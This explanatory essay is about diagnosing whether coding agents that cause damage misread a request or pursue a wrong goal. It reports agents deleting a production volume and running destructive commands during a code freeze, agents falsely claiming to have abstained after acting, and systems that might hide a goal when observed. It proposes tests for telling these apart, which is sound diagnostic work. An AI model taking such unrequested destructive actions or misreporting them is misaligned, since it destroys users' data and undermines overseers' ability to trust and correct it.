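When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether other environments used the volume, and that it had broken its rules against guessing and against destructive actions the user had not requested.

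*Coding Agents Are Guessing* treats the case as one of underspecification, because the instruction did not enforce the limit to staging. In that sense nearly every instruction is underspecified, since nobody lists everything an agent must not delete. A misreading of the request explains little here, because no ordinary reading of a staging task includes deleting a volume to get past a credential error. If the agent's account is right, it understood that it should stay within staging, and its mistake was a false belief about the volume.

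The explanation that the agent disregarded a known limit has more support. Crane says that the rules the agent cited match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules, so the agent probably had them in its input. But the rule it quoted about destructive actions concerns commands in Git, the program that manages versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface. It may have read the rule narrowly, or given it no weight at the time. Crane's post contains the command and the agent's later explanation, but no reasoning from before the deletion that would show which.

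The record therefore supports the claim that the agent took an unrequested action that went against at least the spirit of its rules. It doesn't show that the agent considered those rules and overrode them, and one episode can't show a lasting goal, such as removing any obstacle to a task. The record also comes largely from one side. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* attributes the story to Crane, who was in dispute with both vendors and had contacted lawyers when he wrote his post.

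### The Replit deletion

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* also links underspecified instructions to a 2025 incident involving an agent from the coding platform Replit. The AI Incident Database entry it cites describes an agent that "reportedly executed unauthorized destructive commands during code freeze" and so caused the loss of live data.

A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the software. If the user had told the agent about the freeze, the case differs from "delete the stale branches" because the limit was explicit and the destructive commands broke it on any ordinary reading. In that case, the agent more likely disregarded a limit it knew about than misread the request.

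But "known" has to mean known to the agent when it acted. An agent's harness may shorten a long conversation and drop an early instruction, or the agent may think a code freeze doesn't cover data. To establish disregard, an investigator would need the wording of the freeze and the input the agent had when it ran the commands. Calling the incident "unauthorized" doesn't settle this, because the word describes what the user had allowed, not what the agent thought the user had allowed. From the description alone, disregard is the more likely explanation, but it isn't established.

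### What an agent says afterwards

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of how the agent understood the situation before the deletion, even though it reads like a confession and Crane calls it one.

When a language model explains an earlier action, it writes new text from the conversation so far, which by then includes the damage and a question from someone clearly upset about it. The model could plausibly write "I guessed instead of verifying" whether or not anything like a guess took place. The explanation can also include things the agent learned only after acting. When the agent wrote that it should have checked whether other environments used the volume, it already knew what the deletion had done.

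Liu and colleagues found that agents' accounts can be wrong even about what they did. In 115 runs, a small share (2.6%) of those in which the agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have abstained. In some of these runs, the agent may honestly have noticed the problem only after acting, since several models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Even then, the closing statement misrepresents what the agent had noticed when it acted. The log of tool calls contradicts the claims of abstaining, but it doesn't record how an agent understood a request, so that is much harder to check.

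An agent's explanation after the fact also does little to distinguish a misreading from a wrong goal. Suppose an agent that misread a request says "I guessed" 80% of the time when challenged, and an agent with a wrong goal says so 70% of the time, because training has taught both to apologize. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio is 1.14, which raises the probability of a misreading from 50% to 53%. An agent that wanted to keep its access would also have a good reason to call its action a guess.

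The explanation can still be a useful lead. The agent said it assumed the deletion would stay within staging, so an investigator can search the earlier record for evidence of that assumption, such as a note written before the command.

### Why incidents contain so few questions

An agent that misreads a request but asks about it before acting usually gets an answer and does no harm, so the misreading never becomes an incident. The misreadings that people investigate are therefore the ones in which the agent was sure enough to act.

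To see how this affects the evidence, suppose that 100 agents misread an instruction and 100 have a wrong goal, and that they ask clarifying questions at the earlier invented rates of 25% and 5%. Suppose also that misreaders who ask follow the answer and do no harm, while all the other agents cause an incident, including those with a wrong goal who ask and ignore the answer. Then 25 misreaders ask and do no harm, 75 cause an incident without asking, and all 100 agents with a wrong goal cause one, five of them after asking.

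| | Misreading | Wrong goal | Share that are misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Incidents | 75 | 100 | 43% |
| Incidents without a question | 75 | 95 | 44% |

Once we know that damage occurred, the lack of a question is very weak further evidence of the cause, and it slightly favours a misreading. An investigator who starts from how often each cause led to past incidents, and then treats the lack of a question as further evidence of a wrong goal, counts the same evidence twice.

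The five incidents that contain a question all come from agents with a wrong goal, because each agent asked and then acted against the answer. Real cases would be less clear, since an agent that misread the request can misread the answer too.

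## Tests that separate a misreading from a wrong goal

Developers who suspect a wrong goal can test for one without waiting for the agent to ask a question. They can run the agent repeatedly on a copy of the repository, changing one thing at a time. They might explain the instruction, reword it, or change the repository's contents. With access to the model's internals, they can also alter its activations while it works.

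Robotics researchers have run several tests of this kind, because a simulator can put a robot arm in the same position hundreds of times with a different instruction each time. The robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, are much simpler than a coding agent's, so the results are a better guide to how these tests can mislead than to how a coding agent would do on them.

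### Answering the question

The most direct test is to give the agent the meaning it may have lacked and see what it does. In the branch example, the developers would:

1. copy the repository, including the three unmerged branches;
2. tell the agent that "stale" means already merged, whether or not it asked;
3. have it list the branches that fit this description;
4. let it carry out the task, and record which branches it deletes.

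A misreader should list eight branches and delete those eight. The shrinker can list the same eight but will delete all eleven. The blind agent can't produce a reliable list, so its problem is visible before it deletes anything.

If an agent correctly lists the eight merged branches and then deletes all eleven, a misunderstanding of the answer can't explain the three extra deletions. Without the list, the agent might have deleted all eleven because it misunderstood the answer.

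A system that hides its goal could pass this test by complying. Suppose that after the answer, 90% of systems that misread the instruction delete only the eight branches, and so do 20% of systems with a wrong goal, perhaps because the answer works as a stricter instruction. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then with these invented figures the probability of a misreading rises to 82% when a system deletes eight branches and falls to 11% when it deletes eleven. If half of the systems with a wrong goal hide it and always comply, the probability rises to only 60% after eight deletions and still falls to 20% after eleven. Hiding therefore makes deleting eight much weaker evidence of a misreading, but deleting eleven remains fairly strong evidence of a wrong goal.

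The developers can then make another loosely worded request, such as "clear out the old release files". An agent that only obeyed the explicit answer about branches may go back to deleting as much as it can.

The test also needs controls, because an agent may do better on a second attempt by chance. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, built two controls into a similar test of five robot models. They collected episodes in which a robot had failed and reran each from the same starting position in three ways. One rerun changed only the random seed. Another added a short correction, which a separate model had written after watching the failure. The last added the same correction with its content reversed, for example "left" in place of "right".

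If the robots used the corrections, they should have succeeded most often with the real correction and least often with the reversed one. The table shows the results.

| Models | Failed episodes | Plain retry succeeded | Correction succeeded | Reversed correction succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

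The general models recovered from 12.8% of their failures after the correction, but more than twice as often when they were told nothing. A developer who ran only the correction might wrongly credit it with those recoveries. The real correction also did not clearly outperform the reversed one in any of the five models, so its content made little difference, and the extra words seem to have hindered recovery.

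These robots' failure to improve after an accurate answer is poor evidence of a wrong goal. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, which pairs each whole episode with a single instruction. A model trained on such data can learn to identify the task from language without learning how words should change its movements. When the researchers retrained the models with added instructions for each segment of an episode, the robots moved in the direction the correction specified in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% without the added instructions, where chance is 50%.

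Even so, the retrained models recovered only 12.1% of their failures with a correction and 14.4% with a plain retry. An answer can therefore improve behaviour without leading to success, and a test that counts only completed tasks would miss the improvement. For the branches, recording which ones the agent kept is better than recording whether it got all eleven decisions right.

The experiment shows why the controls are necessary. But its corrections told the robots how to do a task, such as where to grip a carrot, not which task the user meant, so it doesn't measure how well the answer test detects a misread request.

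In the branch example, a plain retry would repeat the original instruction with no explanation. A reversed answer would tell the agent that "stale" means *not* yet merged. This test does no harm on a throwaway copy of the repository, and an agent that uses answers should delete the three unmerged branches. If the agent deletes the eight merged branches whatever the developers tell it, the real answer did not cause its earlier correct result.

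### Varying the wording

Another test gives the agent several instructions that mean the same thing and records what it acts on each time. Rewording can also serve as a control for how often an agent asks questions, but this test uses the agent's errors as evidence.

If a system misread an instruction, rewording the instruction should change what it does. It might delete only the merged branches when told to "delete the branches that we have already merged", but delete all eleven branches when told to "remove the dead branches". Told to "prune the landed branches", it might delete nothing because it doesn't interpret "landed" as programmers' term for "merged". A system whose goal is to shrink the repository would delete all eleven each time.

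The semantic entropy formula can measure this scatter if we apply it to the agent's targets instead of its answers. Suppose the misreader gets five of ten wordings right, deletes everything for three and deletes nothing for two. Its errors split 60% to 40%, so their entropy is 0.97 bits. The shrinker makes the same error all ten times, so the entropy of its errors is 0 bits.

But a system can also make the same error every time because it ignores the words of the instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found robots that did this. They had a language model rewrite the instructions for LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, so that a plate, for example, became a "flat surface used for holding food". OpenVLA-OFT, one of the ten models they tested, completed 97.1% of its tasks with the original instructions and still completed 81.5% with the rewritten ones.

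When the researchers gave the same model a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed, so that success is weak evidence that it understood the instructions. They also changed which object the instruction named, and success fell almost to zero. For example, when told to put the butter in the basket, a robot put in the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore language, but this is too broad to cover all ten. Rewriting the instructions lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, and by 49.7 for the original OpenVLA. Even for OpenVLA-OFT, the effect depended on the group of tasks. A separate experiment in *LangForce* (2026) helps explain why. It trained a model on camera images alone, without instructions. The table compares that model's success with OpenVLA-OFT's on rewritten instructions.

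| Group of tasks | Can the robot tell the task from the scene? | OpenVLA-OFT, rewritten instructions | Model trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Yes | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | Yes | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Long | Yes | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | No | 53.2% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene goes with one task, so a robot can succeed without reading the instruction. In the Goal group, several tasks share a scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them. OpenVLA-OFT did much worse in that group when the wording changed. So stable behaviour under rewording is evidence of understanding only when the robot needs the instruction to identify the task.

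When Fei and colleagues moved the target objects, the robots' performance fell sharply, which suggests that the robots had memorized positions. A robot whose goal was to fetch the soup would go to the soup's new position, so the robots' behavior isn't clear evidence of a goal either.

The branch test therefore needs an instruction for a different task. "Rename the payment-retry branch" works well because renaming a branch doesn't affect the repository's size, so the shrinker has no reason to refuse. An agent that renames the branch but deletes all eleven whenever the request concerns deletion is reading its instructions, while an agent that deletes eleven branches when asked to rename one probably isn't reading them.

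A misreading can also persist across rephrasings if it happens before the wording reaches the part of the system that acts. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot with a separate planner that handles rephrasings, so the part that controls the arm never receives them. The robot's robustness to language comes from this arrangement and is little evidence about the part that moves the arm. A coding agent's harness could have a similar planner. If it turned every request to clean up branches into "delete branches untouched for 90 days", the agent would make the same error with every wording, even though only the planner had misread the request.

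Training can also produce stability. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains robots to keep the same actions when the input changes but its meaning doesn't. Such training could help an agent that understands one wording to handle the others, but it could also spread a misreading of one wording to all of them.

Scattered errors can also mislead, because the amount of scatter depends on who wrote the instructions and how. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (September 2026) reports that robot models completed between 51% and 82% of tasks in LIBERO-Para, another set of reworded LIBERO instructions, and warns that a single score for language robustness would depend heavily on how the instructions were reworded. A developer who tests an agent only with strange wordings may get scattered errors that users would never see. The shrinker could also produce some scatter if it deletes less whenever the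 wording sets an explicit limit.

### Looking inside the model

Two agents that make the same error may differ in what their activations encode about the instruction. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (August 2026), Yin and Zhang looked for the point where a robot model goes wrong in processing a reworded instruction. They studied three models and used LIBERO-Para for the main results.

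The researchers first tested whether a model still associated a paraphrased instruction with the right task. They used ten tasks that shared one scene. For each paraphrase, they compared the movement the model predicted with the movements it predicted for the ordinary instructions of all ten tasks. They counted a match if the nearest movement belonged to the right task, so random guessing would match 10% of the time.

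| Model | Success, ordinary wording | Success, reworded | Nearest movement was the right task | Most of the difference removed by a swap at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.8% | 67.5% | 96.8% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% | 51.6% | 10.5% |
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 73.6% | 94.1% | 31.3% |

The match rates came from a smaller set of 100 scenes, so they aren't directly comparable with the success rates. But they are far above 10%, so the models' movements still often reflected the intended task. In about a third of VLA-Adapter's cases, however, the paraphrased instruction produced a movement nearer to a different task.

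The last column comes from an intervention. In VLA-Adapter, a language model reads the instruction and the camera image, then passes its activations to a separate action stage. This stage has 24 layers, called Bridge-Attention blocks, and the final one comes just before the movement. Yin and Zhang ran the robot twice in the same situation, once with the ordinary instruction and once with a paraphrase. In the paraphrase run, they replaced the language model's activations just before the final block with those from the ordinary run and changed nothing else.

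This one replacement removed 96.8% of the difference between the two predicted movements and raised success with the paraphrase from 60% to 96%. Swapping in activations from a different task shifted the predicted movement towards that task. So information about the task in the final block controls what the robot does.

Yin and Zhang take the swap as proof that the language model preserved the paraphrase's meaning and the action stage mishandled it. The swap alone can't prove this, because the activations it supplies come from the ordinary instruction and already carry the right task. It would have corrected the error even if the language model had lost the paraphrase's meaning.

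Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence. The researchers used eight of the ten tasks to find 32 directions in the activations that consistently separated ordinary wordings from paraphrases. They then removed those directions from the activations for the other two tasks. Because the directions came from different tasks, removing them added no information about what the robot should do. Even so, the difference between the movements fell from 0.436 to 0.228, while removing 32 random directions left it at 0.439. Successes in 20 trials rose from 11 to 18. In at least some of the runs that had failed, the paraphrases must have kept enough information to identify the task, but the change in wording had stopped the action stage from using it.

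The robot has neither lost the instruction's meaning nor pursued a wrong goal. This isn't an ordinary capability failure either, because the robot does the same task well with the usual wording. A coding agent with this fault might write in its notes that the user wants the merged branches deleted, then issue a command that selects branches by age. To an observer, the agent would seem to have misread the instruction, because more familiar wording would fix the problem.

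But the developers would need to repair how the action stage uses the instruction. Yin and Zhang gave that stage a steadier encoding of the instruction, from a language model that doesn't see the camera image, and trained the stage again from scratch. VLA-Adapter's success on reworded instructions rose from 46.8% to 70.9%, although the researchers had trained it only on ordinary wordings. Teaching the language model what the paraphrases meant would have helped little if it already represented most of them well enough.

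In the branch example, the developers would run the agent on "delete the stale branches" and on "delete the branches that we have already merged", then swap the activations for the second instruction into a run of the first. A misreader should then delete only eight branches, while the shrinker should still delete all eleven.

A swap that changes nothing is hard to interpret, though. Swapping at one layer worked in VLA-Adapter, but swapping at the best layer removed only 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. Neither result is evidence of a wrong goal. Yin and Zhang think these models process the task across many layers, so no single swap can correct it. Before interpreting a failed swap, the developers should check that swapping in a completely different instruction, such as the one about renaming, changes what the agent does.

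### Testing for goal-directedness

When Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization, they included a statistical test for whether a system is pursuing any goal at all. The test compares two kinds of explanation for a trajectory *τ*, the sequence of states and actions that someone has observed. In one, the system is an *agent* that acts to achieve some reward function *R*. In the other, it is a *device* *d* that follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. The probability of the trajectory under each kind of explanation is an average over all the possibilities:

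*p*_agent(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*), summing over *R*,

*p*_device(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*), summing over *d*.

Here *η* is the weight given to each reward function or device before observing anything. Low reward in the new situation counts as goal misgeneralization if *p*_agent is larger than *p*_device on average.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible goal was to reach a particular square, and all goals had equal weight. An agent moved towards its goal but sometimes acted at random, while a device reacted only to what was directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. The researchers scripted four kinds of behaviour. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means the behaviour is more probable under that explanation.

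| Behaviour | −log *p*_agent | −log *p*_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a route it has memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test distinguishes a system that goes confidently to the wrong place from one that wanders. The test cases were clean, scripted and set in a tiny environment. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

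It also can't separate a coherent misreading from a wrong goal, and a small calculation with the branches shows why. Suppose there are three possible goals: deleting the merged branches, deleting the branches that nobody has touched for months, and making the repository as small as possible. Each has a weight of one third, and an agent makes the right choice for its goal on each branch 95% of the time. Deleting all eleven branches fits both the age goal and the size goal, each with probability 0.95¹¹ = 0.57. For the merged goal, the agent would have to make three mistakes in eleven choices, which has a probability of about 0.00008. The average is

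*p*_agent = (0.57 + 0.57 + 0.00008) / 3 = 0.38.

If a device flips a coin for each branch, it deletes all eleven with probability 0.5¹¹ = 0.0005. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is then 99.9%. That 99.9% is still split evenly between the age goal and the size goal. The misreader and the shrinker both pass as agents, and they get the same score because they did the same thing.

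The blind agent also passes the test, even though the calculation assumes that an agent can see what it needs and so nearly rules out the blind agent's real goal. The test detects a capability failure only when the agent's behaviour becomes incoherent.

The result also depends on which devices are considered. A simple rule that deletes every branch is also a device, and it fits the deletions perfectly. If the possible devices are the four rules for deleting or keeping merged and unmerged branches, with the same 5% error rate, *p*_device rises to 0.14 and the probability of an agent falls to 73%. A rule explains the deletions nearly as well as a goal does because deleting a list of branches takes so little planning.

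A repository with several branches that people worked on yesterday would be more informative. An agent that understands "stale" as "untouched" will leave those branches alone, while the shrinker will delete them if it can. This separates the two targets, but developers still need the answer test to see whether an agent that follows the age rule would drop that rule once it learned what the user meant.

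### The four tests compared

Developers shouldn't multiply the results of these tests, because they aren't independent evidence. A system that hides its goal under observation might pass both the answer test and the wording test because it is hiding that goal, just as it might ask a question for show. A system that ignores language could fail both without having any goal to hide. The table describes what usually happens if the system can read instructions and isn't hiding anything.

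| Test | Misreading | Capability failure | Wrong goal | What a clarifying question adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | Moves to the intended target | Understands the answer but can't carry it out | Keeps the old target | Shows which meaning to supply, though the test also works on an agent that never asked |
| Vary the wording | Errors change with the words | Fails with every wording | Makes the same error with every wording but still responds to other tasks | Can show which words cause trouble, if the agent asks only after some wordings |
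| Look inside the model | Swapping in a clear wording corrects the action | The swap doesn't supply the missing ability | The swap changes little, though one from a different task has an effect | Suggests which readings to look for |
| Test for goal-directedness | Passes as an agent if the misreading is coherent | Passes only if the system has a competent workaround | Passes as an agent | Almost nothing, because a system may need information for either a right or a wrong target |
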